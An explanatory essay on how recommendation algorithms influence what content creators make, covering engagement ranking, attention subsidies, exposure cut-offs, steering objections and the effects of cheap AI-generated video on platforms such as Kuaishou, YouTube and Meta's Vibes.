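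Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a related effect on real platforms. For six weeks, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a random group of users on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The 742 people in the study didn't know when the hiding began. Those whose feeds became less toxic also wrote posts and comments that were less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

This adds causal evidence on the tone of what people post, which the experiments with extra exposure lacked. However, the browser extension changed what people read, not how the platforms ranked what they wrote. Their writing may have become less toxic partly because they had fewer nasty comments to answer. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), another large experiment, found that users shared fewer toxic posts mostly because they viewed fewer posts overall. Less viewing can't fully explain the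 extension's result, which concerns the average toxicity of what people wrote.

The extension also reduced the time people spent on Facebook in the browser by 9% and the number of advertisements they saw there by 27%. Platforms therefore have a financial reason to keep toxic posts, at least in the short run. But users may still be better off without them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of someone who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments underneath, so the posts increase their engagement while reducing their enjoyment.

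### The case for engagement ranking

Platforms can't easily rank by quality because they can't observe it directly. Immorlica and colleagues describe quality ranking as an idealised benchmark. Surveys and "not interested" buttons provide some information, but Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely have this feedback for a given post. Data on clicks and viewing time are far more plentiful.

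Engagement ranking also gives creators a reason to make an effort, which random recommendation doesn't. In the example with free tricks, mean quality is 0.67 under engagement ranking, the same as under ranking by quality, and zero under random recommendation. This matters most where content made without effort is of little use, such as a chess lesson the teacher hasn't prepared. Random recommendation has a bigger advantage where people are happy with casual posts, such as a friend's holiday pictures, and tricks would only spoil those posts.

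Whether creators put that effort into quality or tricks depends partly on how the platform measures engagement. A misleading thumbnail can get a click, but if the viewer leaves after five seconds, it adds almost nothing to watch time. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time should have made that trick less useful, though it also rewarded padding. In the model, creators give up tricks altogether only when improving quality takes less effort than using tricks to raise the platform's measure of engagement.

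Viewers must also be able to leave. If they accepted everything, creators in the two-creator example would put all their effort into tricks and none into quality, because tricks take less effort to produce the same engagement. Immorlica and colleagues assume that viewers can judge an item before they consume it. That is a strong assumption for clickbait, which works because people can't tell what is behind the title. Viewers who feel cheated may avoid the channel next time, so a creator who wants a lasting audience has more reason to work on quality than one who needs a single viral hit.

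Replacing engagement ranking doesn't always make people happier, either. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, news or material that might appeal across party lines. On average, they narrowed the gap between users' feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly under the two rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

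Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximize the time these users spent there. This resembles the prediction that engagement ranking can produce less engagement than an alternative, but the causes must be different, because the experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people on desktop computers and so gave creators no reason to change what they posted. Stray and colleagues expect that if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, creators would become more constructive and hostility between the parties would fall further.

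## What happens when a platform designs its ranking with creators' responses in mind?

Giving every user the best match available now can leave users with worse choices later, because creators who attract too few users may quit. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, five of eight users prefer one creator and three prefer another, who needs four users to make staying worthwhile. If the platform gives every user their favorite, the second creator quits. But one of the five users who prefer the first creator likes the second almost as much, so the platform can keep both creators by sending that user to the second, which gives each creator four users.

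Suppose this user gets 0.9 from the first creator and 0.8 from the second, while the three users at risk get 0.9 from their favourite and 0.3 from the alternative. With the switch, this user gets 0.1 less per period, but the other three avoid a combined loss of 1.8. A ranker that considers each user separately won't make the switch, because this user would be worse off. The first creator also loses a viewer.

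To find such a switch, a designer has to predict how creators will respond to the ranking as well as how viewers will respond to posts. This is harder when creators also decide how much effort to put in.

### Unwanted views as a reward

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, by the economists Chen, Li and Preuss, first models a platform that shows viewers anything in their favourite category, regardless of quality. A careless cooking video then gets as many views as a good one, so creators make no effort and viewers leave. Showing only videos that meet a minimum quality partly solves the problem, because able creators will make enough effort to meet it.

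The recommendation rule that earns the platform the most money also shows some people videos that aren't worth their time. In the model, a video's quality is its creator's ability multiplied by effort, and creators work harder for a larger audience. Watching anything, including an ad, takes some of a viewer's attention, and viewers get nothing from videos outside their favourite category. The platform earns its money from ads, and viewers tolerate more of them when the content is better.

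Suppose a cook has ability 1 and 100 cooking fans. The cook's effort is the square root of the audience size, each cooking fan gets 0.1 × ability × effort from the video, and every viewer loses 0.4 by watching. When all 100 fans watch, the cook's effort is 10 and the video is worth 1 to each of them before that loss. If the platform also shows the video to 21 football fans, who get nothing from it, effort rises to 11 and the video is worth 1.1 to each cooking fan, a total gain of 10. The football fans lose 0.4 each, or 8.4 in total, so the gain is larger than the loss.

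Chen and colleagues call such unwanted views attention subsidies. Their rule for showing a video to one more person adds two quantities:

(value to that viewer − cost of attention) + (extra effort × what a unit of effort is worth to the interested viewers)

The platform shows the video to a viewer if the sum is positive. For the first extra football fan, the sum is −0.4 + (0.05 × 10) = 0.1. Each further viewer adds less effort than the one before, so the sum falls to zero at an audience of about 156. Lukewarm cooking fans can also provide subsidies, and the platform uses them before football fans because they get something from the video.

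The platform benefits through ads. If it knows exactly how many ads each viewer will put up with, the 21 extra views let it show 25 more ads to cooking fans, but it must show football fans 21 fewer to keep them watching.

### The exposure cut-off

Creators below a certain ability get no exposure at all. With the same numbers, the best rule for the platform is as follows:

| Creator's ability | Viewers | Effort | Value to each cooking fan |
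|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.4 | 100 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 156 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 225 | 15 | 1.80 |

The audience jumps from zero to 100 viewers when a creator's ability reaches 0.4, which Chen and colleagues call an attention cliff. With a smaller audience, this creator would put in too little effort to make the video worth watching. With 50 viewers, for example, effort would fall to about 7 and the video would be worth 0.28 to each fan, less than the 0.4 needed to make watching worthwhile. Above an ability of 0.8, creators start to receive views from outside their category.

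Platforms seldom know how capable a creator is, but they can announce how much exposure each level of quality will earn and let creators choose. Creators who get the same exposure then make videos of the same quality, and the more capable ones do so with less effort. This makes exposure a less efficient incentive, so the platform raises the cut-off for receiving it.

Exposure also becomes less useful as a reward once a creator has a lot of it. Suppose the platform can earn one cent by showing an ad in place of a video. If another view is worth two cents to the creator, the platform should show the video rather than pay cash. If the creator is so well known that another view is worth only half a cent, the platform should show the ad and pay the creator that cent. In the model, when each extra view is worth less than the one before, the platform therefore rewards most creators with exposure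 alone and pays cash only to the most able.

Sponsorship makes exposure valuable to many creators. Chen and colleagues cite a projection that sponsored content will bring American creators 59% of their social media revenue in 2026, compared with 24.4% from platforms' payments. Their model also implies that more profitable ads improve recommendations, because it becomes too expensive for the platform to give creators views that users don't want. Limits on targeted advertising could make recommendations worse.

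The argument holds only if viewers must spend attention on an unwanted post before they can skip it. That is plausible for a photo or a short text, but a football fan who swipes past the cook's video after one second loses little, and the cook gains little. The platform must also be able to observe quality. If it measures engagement instead, a minimum standard could reward the gaming tricks described in the previous section.

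Qian and Jain (2024), in *Digital Content Creation*, study a platform that shares advertising revenue with creators. They also find that the platform can gain by recommending items that aren't a viewer's ideal match. Such biased recommendations can lead creators to make better content. For instance, a comedian who automatically gets every comedy fan has little reason to improve, but might work harder if the ranker sometimes sent those fans to an excellent drama. They find that the platform, viewers and creators can all benefit. Viewers may be worse off, however, when they know more and depend less on recommendations, perhaps because people who choose for themselves pick the closest match, however little effort went into it.

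### Viewer satisfaction and creator output

A platform can also influence creators by changing the amount of exploration in its ranking. Yao and co-authors show in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) that more precise matching makes viewers more satisfied but leads creators to produce less.

Strongly favouring one creator over another may give both less reason to post more. Suppose two creators have each made ten videos, and each one's share of a viewer's attention is proportional to their number of videos times the weight the ranker gives them. If the weights are equal, an eleventh video raises its maker's share from 50% to 52.4%. If one creator has 19 times the other's weight, the shares are 95% and 5%, and an eleventh video from either creator raises that creator's share by less than half a percentage point.

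A platform that wants more output therefore has a reason to explore more, even if viewers end up somewhat less satisfied. This need not conflict with the models by Hron's and Acharya's groups, in which randomness made content more alike and, in Acharya's simulations, left both creators and users worse off. Creators in those models chose what to make, while creators in this one keep to a fixed niche and choose only how much to produce. More exploration could thus bring a platform more videos but less variety.

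Field experiments on small creators are consistent with the trade-off. Extra exposure led these creators to upload more, and removing half of their videos from some feeds slightly increased viewing. But the experiments changed who received exposure, not how precisely a whole platform matches content to viewers.

In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) try to change what creators make by giving more weight to viewers whom existing content serves badly. Creators tend to crowd around the most visible audience because they see only their own results, while the platform knows what everyone watches and likes. One simulation has five users with different tastes, one in the centre and four around it, and five creators, who could each serve a different user. But the creators move in small steps and keep only the changes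 that increase their reward. Two end up in the centre, while a third hovers between two outer users and satisfies neither. When the platform halves the reward for serving the central user, creators leave the centre and spread out.

A platform can identify the users creators are neglecting without knowing in advance who they are. It groups similar users, measures each group's satisfaction and repeatedly lowers the weight of satisfied groups relative to the others. It can then pay creators more for serving the heavily weighted groups, or draw those groups' recommendations from a longer shortlist so that more creators discover these users. In simulations with invented users, longer shortlists worked best and left every group better off. Adding randomness for the same groups raised average welfare but made it more unequal.

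An earlier paper by some of the same researchers gives a reason to doubt that intervention is necessary. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* proves that when a platform shows each user several of the closest matches, users lose only a small share of the possible welfare to competition between creators. The loss shrinks as the platform shows more items. The proof assumes that users choose with some randomness and that creators learn with "no regret", as explained earlier. The creators in the five-taste simulation don't meet the no-regret assumption because they only try small changes. Whether a platform should intervene therefore depends partly on whether real creators would consider large changes, such as a cook with few viewers starting a football channel.

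### Dropping creators who stop trying

Platforms usually judge a new video partly by how its creator's earlier ones did. If a creator's reputation changes slowly, one good video barely improves it. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* that standard learning algorithms can make creators' effort fade towards zero for this reason.

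Suppose an item made with effort q costs q^β, as in the earlier contests, and each recommendation earns the creator 1. In their basic model, the effort raises the creator's chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most ηq, where η is the learning rate, or how strongly the algorithm reacts to new results. If the creator values each round δ times as much as the one before it, the effort is worth at most

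ηq(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = ηqδ/(1 − δ)

With β at 2, a creator therefore never puts in more effort than ηδ/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, this limit is 0.09 when η is 0.01 and 0.009 when η is 0.001. Engineers commonly lower the learning rate η as data accumulate, which makes sense if quality is fixed but discourages effort from creators who can vary their quality.

The proposed remedy is to permanently stop recommending any creator who falls below a set standard even once. With ten similar creators, each expects a tenth of the next round's recommendations, which is worth 0.09 today. When β is 2, that is enough to justify effort of up to 0.3 to stay eligible. If the platform sets the standard just below 0.3, everyone meets it until the final round, when there are no future recommendations to lose. If the standard is much higher, creators do better to make no effort and accept removal.

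With 100 creators, the highest standard they would meet falls to about 0.09, because each has a smaller share to protect. A more elaborate version of the algorithm gives creators separate standards and audiences, so they compete less with each other and can sustain more effort. In the earlier models, creators put in less effort when they specialised and faced less competition, but here the threat of removal keeps them working.

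The proofs assume that after each round the platform sees what every creator made, including videos it didn't recommend, and that creators plan all their content in advance. A real platform has only noisy evidence of quality, so permanently removing creators could end someone's career over one misjudged video.

Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, propose charging creators an entry fee and adding the money to the rewards. The fee discourages people who intend to make little effort, and the platform can divide the rewards to maximise either the average quality or the expected quality of the best item. A fee would also discourage hobbyists who make good videos but expect no income from them.

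Other platforms may worry more that good newcomers never start. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, models a short trial in which new creators receive some guaranteed views and must pass a test. Their effort depends on how much a better video improves their chance of passing, so a test that nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails does little to motivate them. A given number of guaranteed views motivates creators most when the views come early.

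### Planning for the whole ecosystem

Boutilier and colleagues argue that platforms should model viewers and creators jointly, including how they affect each other. They imagine an "omnipotent" recommender that could have any creator make anything. It would spread creators across the range of viewers' tastes as a retail chain chooses sites for its shops, with the best place for each creator depending on where the others were. No platform can do this, because creators have their own skills, costs and interests. The most it can do is choose a ranking and other incentives that lead creators roughly toward that arrangement.

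Boutilier and colleagues also suggest that platforms give creators more information. A creator with few views can't easily tell whether nobody wants the subject, the video is poor or too many others have made something similar, and each problem calls for a different response. The platform often knows the reason, and it could point out audiences that lack suitable content or suggest improvements to individual creators, as long as it protected viewers' private data and rival creators' plans.

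A platform that plans this way needs a formula for weighing one person's gain against another's. In the example with eight users, it has to decide whether the benefit to three users justifies the small loss to a fourth user and to the larger creator. Boutilier and colleagues think writing down such a formula would force designers to examine the trade-offs they already make, but they acknowledge that designers can't use it to determine which trade-offs are right.

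| Proposal | What the platform changes | Predicted result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Gives unwanted views to able creators and none to the least able | More effort | Quality is observable and skipping costs attention |
| Qian and Jain | Recommends some imperfect matches | Better content, and everyone can gain | Creators share advertising revenue |
| *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* | Explores more | More output, slightly less satisfied viewers | Creators keep their niches |
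| Yao and colleagues | Gives more weight to badly served viewers | Creators spread out | Creators adjust in small steps |
| Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues | Drops creators who make too little effort | Effort lasts | The platform sees everyone's content |
| Boutilier and colleagues | Plans for viewers and creators jointly | Useful creators stay | Good predictions and an agreed goal |

### Do platforms use these methods?

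Boutilier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few if any large platforms optimised the whole ecosystem, but narrower methods have been used in real feeds. LinkedIn deployed one in its newsfeed, described in *Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Yuan and colleagues, 2021). A model predicts how much readers' feedback will encourage each creator, and the feed uses those predictions to direct readers' attention. The researchers, all LinkedIn employees, report that people created significantly more and that readers' experience did not suffer.

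Such claims are difficult to test because attention that goes to one creator may come from another. A comparison between favoured and ordinary creators can therefore show a gain even if total output stays the same. Tu and colleagues discuss how to run experiments despite these effects.

Yao, Liao and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, tested their reweighting method for three weeks on a large, unnamed short-video platform. They report that engagement and the diversity of content both increased. But longer shortlists can make feeds more varied even if nobody makes anything new, and three weeks is little time for creators to change direction. As evidence that creators respond, they cite a correlation of 0.2 between a topic's exposure and its number of new videos, but this could equally arise because topics with more videos get shown more.

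Some platforms demote particular kinds of post to discourage people from making them. Facebook did this to engagement bait in 2017, and YouTube announced in October 2026 that it would do the same to reposted clips. These rules are much simpler than the models, but they are public examples of platforms designing a ranking around creators' behaviour. Exploration is also common and gives newcomers some exposure, but platforms need it anyway to learn viewers' tastes, so its use doesn't show that they are trying to influence what creators make.

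### Who benefits?

A platform funded by ads wants content that brings in advertising revenue, which may differ from the content best for viewers. Chen and colleagues compare such a platform with a hypothetical planner who shows no ads and cares only about viewers. If the platform knew exactly how many ads each person would tolerate, and watching were little burden to viewers, the platform and the planner would choose the same content. But the platform would add so many ads that viewers were no better off than if they had stayed away.

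In practice, a platform can't tell keen viewers from lukewarm ones so precisely. If it shows as many ads as a keen viewer will tolerate, the lukewarm ones leave. Keen viewers therefore keep some of the benefit, and the platform undervalues content that they would particularly enjoy. If each extra bit of exposure is worth less to creators than the last, the platform sets a higher cut-off than the planner and gives no creator more exposure than the planner would. Total quality in each category is no higher than under the planner and may be lower. Small categories are most at risk, and some may disappear even though viewers would have been better off with them.

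The planner, who has no profit motive, would distribute exposure differently but would still use attention subsidies and a cut-off. Football fans would still see some cooking videos, and the least able cooks would still have no audience.

### The objection to steering creators

Steering means choosing an algorithm because of how people will change in response to it, and every ranking change in the table could be used this way. One objection is that creators should decide what to make without a company planning their reactions. A theorem by Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues shows that a platform could steer creators in any direction, meaning toward any particular mix of features, even one that viewers dislike. If the platform drops creators who depart from the chosen direction, all creators follow it at equilibrium.

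The model exaggerates this power because a new viewer arrives every round, however bad the last recommendation was. A real platform that kept making bad recommendations would lose its audience. But many kinds of content can keep an audience, so a platform could still use the same method to get creators to make better cooking videos or criticize its advertisers less.

A platform influences what creators make even if it ignores their responses when designing its ranking. Yao, Liao and colleagues argue that any way of matching content to viewers affects what creators believe people want, and so what they make next. In the example of the explainer and the provocation, provocations took over the pool even though the platform had only raised the weight on comments. On the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, a summary of research by Hron and colleagues warns that small technical choices may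 affect creators' behaviour "significantly and unexpectedly", and suggests using the researchers' model to check a ranking before a platform adopts it.

This reply is a convincing argument for predicting creators' responses, but it doesn't justify everything a platform might do with the predictions. If a company foresees that giving comments more weight in its ranking will lead creators to make many more provocative posts, and decides against the change, it is steering creators, but few people would object. A platform that steers creators for its own benefit or misleads them about their audience is harder to defend.

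Attention subsidies can mislead creators, who treat view counts as evidence of what people want. The cook with 121 viewers cannot know that 21 of them were football fans who would rather have watched something else. Someone might quit a job because of such figures. LinkedIn's method raises a similar concern, since the feedback a person receives depends partly on a prediction about what will keep them posting.

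Some of these methods work only if creators know about them. A minimum standard or a threat of removal can't motivate creators who are unaware of it. Telling creators which audiences lack content leaves the decision with them. Reweighting viewers and redirecting feedback, however, can influence creators who don't know about either method.

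## What changes when AI makes content cheap to produce?

A creator who has worked out what content the ranking favours still has to make it, which takes time and money. The French outlets that moved into video on Instagram took months to make the change. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, video or code on request, can cut the delay to days.

*After One-Click Video*, whose first author makes short videos professionally, describes how production sped up after the language model Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026 and people began asking it to write programs that draw a video frame by frame. The author's team used to take five days to make a five-minute science video. The team now makes three to five a day, with the author checking each one, and could make about twenty if it cared only about how they looked.

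Production costs also limit how many videos creators make. Suppose the viewers in a niche bring in $1,000 of advertising revenue a day, which all new videos share equally. If a video costs $100 to make, the niche supports ten a day, because an eleventh would push everyone's share below the cost. If a video costs $1, the niche supports a thousand. At that cost, creators can also profit from an audience that brings in only $5 a day, so some viewers could get videos on subjects nobody covered before.

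Creators can also try more versions of the same idea. Suppose a version's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A creator who makes one version averages 0.5, while one who makes nine and keeps the best averages 0.9. The second creator can choose the best version from the results without understanding how the algorithm works. Once a version does well, hundreds of other channels can copy it within days.

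The same speed could help a platform correct a mistake. In the example of the explainer and the provocation, creators with AI tools could return to making explainers almost as fast as they had stopped, if they noticed that the platform had restored the old weights.

### AI videos on a Chinese platform

*Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users after it gave creators an AI tool for generating videos. The paper doesn't name the platform, but four of its authors work at Kuaishou, one of the largest in China. The data come from the platform's Local Life channel ("local life" is the usual Chinese term for restaurants, shops and other nearby services). Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the tool, and AI videos made up about 30% of uploads.

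The researchers matched each of 2,497 creators who took up the tool in late March 2025 with one who didn't use it but had a similar following, past uploads and past views. Over the next two months, the AI users typically uploaded four more videos than their counterparts. Despite the extra videos, both groups collected about the same total number of "valid views", which last at least seven seconds or, for shorter videos, until the end. The AI users may still have saved a lot of work.

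Viewers were less interested in the AI videos. In 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, the rate of valid views was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos, and the rate of complete views was 2.7 points lower. The gap in complete views probably understates the difference in interest, because shorter videos are easier to finish and the AI videos averaged 21 seconds, compared with 41 for the others.

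The platform's ranking partly offset the extra volume. An AI video typically appeared in feeds 59 fewer times in its first month than a similar human-made one, and its exposure declined sooner. Over the year, after AI uploads rose, new AI videos tended to be shown less, and more of them were shown ten times or fewer. As the supply of AI videos grew, the average share of each video that people watched hardly changed across the whole channel.

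Shi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm moderates the effect of mass production. A ranker can do this without detecting AI, because it lowers the score of any video that people swipe past. But crowding could explain part of the pattern, since many similar videos compete for the same viewers. The type of algorithm also mattered. People whose recommendations relied on feedback from viewers in general saw fewer AI videos than similar people whose recommendations relied on their own feedback.

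The comparison of creators provides little evidence about the heaviest users of AI. Creators who took up the tool had uploaded an average of 20 videos in the previous two weeks, but those the researchers could match averaged only seven. The researchers also counted a video as AI-made only if it came from the platform's own tool. When they ran a detector on a sample of supposedly human videos, it flagged 24% as AI-generated. Some of these may be false alarms, but any AI videos in the human group would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

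### AI-written titles

AI can also take over a small part of a creator's work, such as writing titles. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment on a large short-video platform in Asia. In August 2023, the platform offered AI-written titles to about a million creators for two weeks, while roughly another million had to write their own. Viewers rarely notice the titles, which appear in small type in a corner of the screen, but the recommender uses them to work out what a video is about. Before the experiment, only 61% of videos had a title.

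Access to the tool made a video 41% more likely to have a title and increased valid views by 1.6%. It also made the recommender's predictions of likes, shares and follows more accurate. The two groups of creators were competing for the same viewers, so the 1.6% does not measure how much total viewing would grow if every creator had the tool.

The gain came mostly from videos that would otherwise have had no title. When creators would have written a title anyway, the AI title reduced valid views by 38%, although a newer model might do better than one from 2023. Creators who heavily rewrote the AI's suggestion got better results than those who used an unedited AI title or wrote their own, but people who put that much effort into a title may also make better videos.

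### Testing a flood of new videos

In the one-audience contest, where creators compete on quality, cutting production costs to a quarter doubles the quality of every item if β is 2 and the number of creators stays the same. But cheaper tools attract newcomers, and the added competition makes many creators put in less effort. If the number of creators also rises from two to ten, average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.36, while the quality of the item viewers see rises from 0.80 to 1.38.

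This is good for viewers only because the ranker in the contest always identifies the best item. A real platform has to learn which videos are good, partly by showing new ones to people. *After One-Click Video* models this as trial viewing in three layers. A new video goes to 100 viewers, then to 500 if it does well, then to 2,500. The total number of trial views in each layer is fixed, and 5% of new videos are good initially.

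If the number of new videos grows tenfold, each gets a tenth as many trial viewers. If 50% of viewers finish a good video and 40% finish a mediocre one, a trial with 100 viewers per video usually identifies the better one, because chance typically shifts each result by only about five percentage points. With ten viewers, chance typically shifts each result by about 16 points, which is more than the difference between the videos. The platform could keep the number of trial viewers per video the same, but people who used to spend 10% of their viewing time on untested videos would then spend all of it on them.

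The paper reports these results for the top pool, the videos that reach the last layer:

| Growth in new videos | What creators add | Good videos in the top pool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ordinary videos | Almost all |
| 3 times | Videos tuned to pass the trial | About 7% |
| 10 times | Ordinary videos | About 12% |
| 100 times | Ordinary videos | About 0.1% |
| 100 times | Good and ordinary videos in the original proportions | About 10% |

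The 7% is not a measurement. The model's numbers are illustrative, and its description of trial viewing is based on the authors' industry experience, not on anything platforms have published. The 7% also assumes that every added video is just good enough at attracting trial viewers to pass. Even then, the trial is better than picking at random. If five good videos in 100 become five in 300, good videos make up 1.7% of uploads but 7% of the top pool, about four times as much.

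The paper also reports results with each of the model's numbers halved and doubled in turn. Depending on which number changed, it took between a threefold and a fortyfold increase in uploads for good videos to fall below half of the top pool. The general trend, that good videos lose share as uploads grow, is more convincing than any of these figures, because people's time is limited and each trial of a video uses some of it.

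The Chinese platform had not reached the point where the model predicts trouble. Even if none of the AI videos replaced other uploads, a 30% share means they increased uploads by only about 43%. Real platforms also have information the model leaves out, such as a video's title and how the creator's earlier videos did. Relying on past results would make it harder for newcomers to find an audience, and *After One-Click Video* predicts that platforms will protect established creators this way.

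The paper proposes having machines check whether routine videos are acceptable and having trusted people pick the best of the more ambitious work. The writing platform Medium has used human nominations since 2023, and WeChat invited the paper's first author to help test a similar scheme in October 2026. Experts can judge a video without using up ordinary viewers' time, but they can watch only a small share of uploads.

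### What holds back mass production

Some publishers and platforms have limited AI content before any algorithm ranks it. *After One-Click Video* gives three examples. The programming site Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers in December 2022. A science fiction magazine closed to submissions in February 2023 after blocking more than 500 machine-written ones in twenty days. Since September 2023, Amazon has limited self-publishing authors to three new books a day, which still allows more than a thousand a year.

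YouTube has also removed accounts that posted "AI slop", or low-effort generated content, as Mercante (2026) reports in *The creator economy’s stance on AI is shifting — again*. Its October 2026 change reduces the reach of reposted clips, another low-effort way to fill a channel.

More videos also reduce what each one earns if the total payment is fixed. TikTok's American creator fund started in 2020 with $200 million. One well-known creator said his or her pay fell from about 5 cents per thousand views to 2.5 cents as more people joined. Falling pay would deter creators with high costs first, so it could drive out people who film and edit their own work before people who generate videos for almost nothing.

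Most creators now use AI in some way. In a November 2025 poll by the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy, which Mercante cites, 87% said they had used AI more over the previous year, and 86% planned to increase their use further. Creators can use AI without generating whole videos. Gigi Robinson, a podcast host whom Mercante interviewed, uses it for analytics, brainstorming and organising files, and regards it as a way to speed up existing work. Analysing results faster can still help creators respond to the ranking, because they can adjust their content sooner.

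Creators who depend on sponsors also have a reason to keep filming, even if AI-generated videos would rank just as well. Mercante reports that some brands remain reluctant to use AI-generated creator content.

### Feeds that generate their own items

Creators have to notice what the ranking rewards and decide to make it, however fast their tools are. A platform that generated items itself could skip both steps. In the comedy and drama model, a viewer with tastes (0.6, 0.8) might have a pool of one pure comedy, (1, 0), and one pure drama, (0, 1). A ranker can at best show the drama, which is worth 0.8 to this viewer. A generator could make a new item, (0.6, 0.8), whose vector is the same length as the other two and which is worth 1.

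A recommendation system that could generate content would no longer be restricted to existing items. It could make several versions of a video, show them to a few people, record their reactions and adjust the next version within hours. Engineers also use the term "generative recommendation" for models that only produce the identifier of an existing item.

The AI feeds that companies have launched so far mostly rely on users to decide what to make. In September 2025, Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of entirely AI-generated clips, and by February 2026 it was testing a separate app for it, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). Users can also remix each other's clips. Meta instructs them to describe the changes they want to the image or animation and post the result. Someone who sees a popular clip can therefore publish a variation within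 minutes, without leaving the app.

Meta said that people generated three times as much content in its Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* (2026) points out that the comparison is skewed because Vibes did not exist a year earlier.

In July 2026, Meta launched Pocket, which does something similar for games. Users describe a small game, the app writes the code, and other people can find the result in a social feed (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). By late August, it was available across the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*).

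In Vibes and Pocket, a person still has to ask for each item, so the pool of content depends on what users want to make, even though they can make it much faster. Meta has said it plans to go further. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) said that new AI models would let it "create personalized content specifically for people", and that it would phase in the technology over time. It has since released its own image and video generators. The image generator can draw on Instagram for social context, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*.

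A platform that generated content itself might also have no outside creators to object to what its ranking rewards, as BuzzFeed and some political parties objected to Facebook's 2018 formula. Unless its designers built in limits, nothing would stop a generator tuned to attract comments from making divisive posts.

Viewers could still reject AI videos. People on the Chinese platform were less interested in them, but those videos were made with a general tool in 2024 and 2025. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to better videos made to suit each viewer.

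OpenAI's experience suggests that cost is a further obstacle. It launched a video app with its Sora 2 model in September 2025 and withdrew the app on April 26, 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that the app used too much computing power. OpenAI now plans to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Meta has more money to spend on computing. It planned up to $135 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Goldman (2026) in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*, though only part of that could go towards generating content.

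Making a separate video for each viewer is especially expensive because the platform can't spread the cost over an audience. If a video costs $1 to generate and a thousand people watch it, each view costs a tenth of a cent. If only one person watches it, that view costs $1, far more than a platform normally earns from showing an ad. Until generation becomes much cheaper, a platform would do better to make videos for groups of people with similar tastes, or to generate only the parts that need to differ, such as the opening or the title.

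## Does choosing only among existing items limit what a ranker can bring about?

An ordinary ranker only puts existing posts in order, so it can't show people anything that nobody has made. On any given day, it has far less influence over what exists than a system that writes posts or generates videos itself. Over months, though, a ranker can influence which posts there are to choose from.

### The fixed-pool argument

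A system's action space is the set of outputs it can choose between. For a ranker, each output is an ordering of items from the pool. If the pool holds 1,000 items and the feed has ten places, there are 1,000 options for the first place, 999 for the second and so on down to 991 for the tenth. The number of possible feeds is

1,000 × 999 × … × 991 ≈ 10^30

All of these feeds draw on the same 1,000 items. If none of the items explains how to appeal against a parking fine, none of the 10^30 feeds does either, and a better model or a different ranking objective would not change that. The ranker could fill the feed with the ten angriest posts in the pool, but it could not show anything angrier than the angriest one.

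Much of the theory behind search engines also treats the pool as fixed. It rests on the probability ranking principle, under which a search engine orders documents by how likely each is to be relevant to the query. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, object that publishers respond to rankings. They imagine a web page with several sections, one of which contains information found nowhere else. The publisher cares mainly about searches that match the other sections. If the page ranks low in those searches, the publisher may delete the unique section to make the rest stand out. People who later look for that information won't find it, even though the search engine only sorted existing pages.

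### Where the argument breaks down

The fixed-pool argument assumes that the same items would exist whatever the ranking. This is true on any given day, because creators have already made that day's posts. It is false over a longer period, because creators see how today's posts did before they make tomorrow's:

today's feed = an ordering of items from today's pool

tomorrow's pool = what creators make or keep after seeing how today's pool ranked

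A system's reach is the range of outcomes that varying its outputs can bring about, whether or not anyone intends them. A ranker's reach can be wide even if its action space is narrow at every moment. Suppose a platform has only two ranking rules and picks one each month. Over a year, it can follow any of 2^12, or 4,096, sequences of rules. Many of these will lead to much the same pool, since creators are slow to respond and some changes cancel out, but others will lead to different pools. In the example of the explainer and the provocation, two months with a higher weight on comments raised the share of provocations in the pool from half to 85%.

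A ranker can also prevent items from being made. Nguyen points out that a system learning which newcomers to promote also affects whether effort is worthwhile for them, before the platform knows anything about them. Someone who expects no early exposure may never upload a first video, so no later ranking can include it.

None of this establishes how large the influence is. If creators ignored rankings altogether, the pool would be the same under all 4,096 sequences.

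### Measuring the influence

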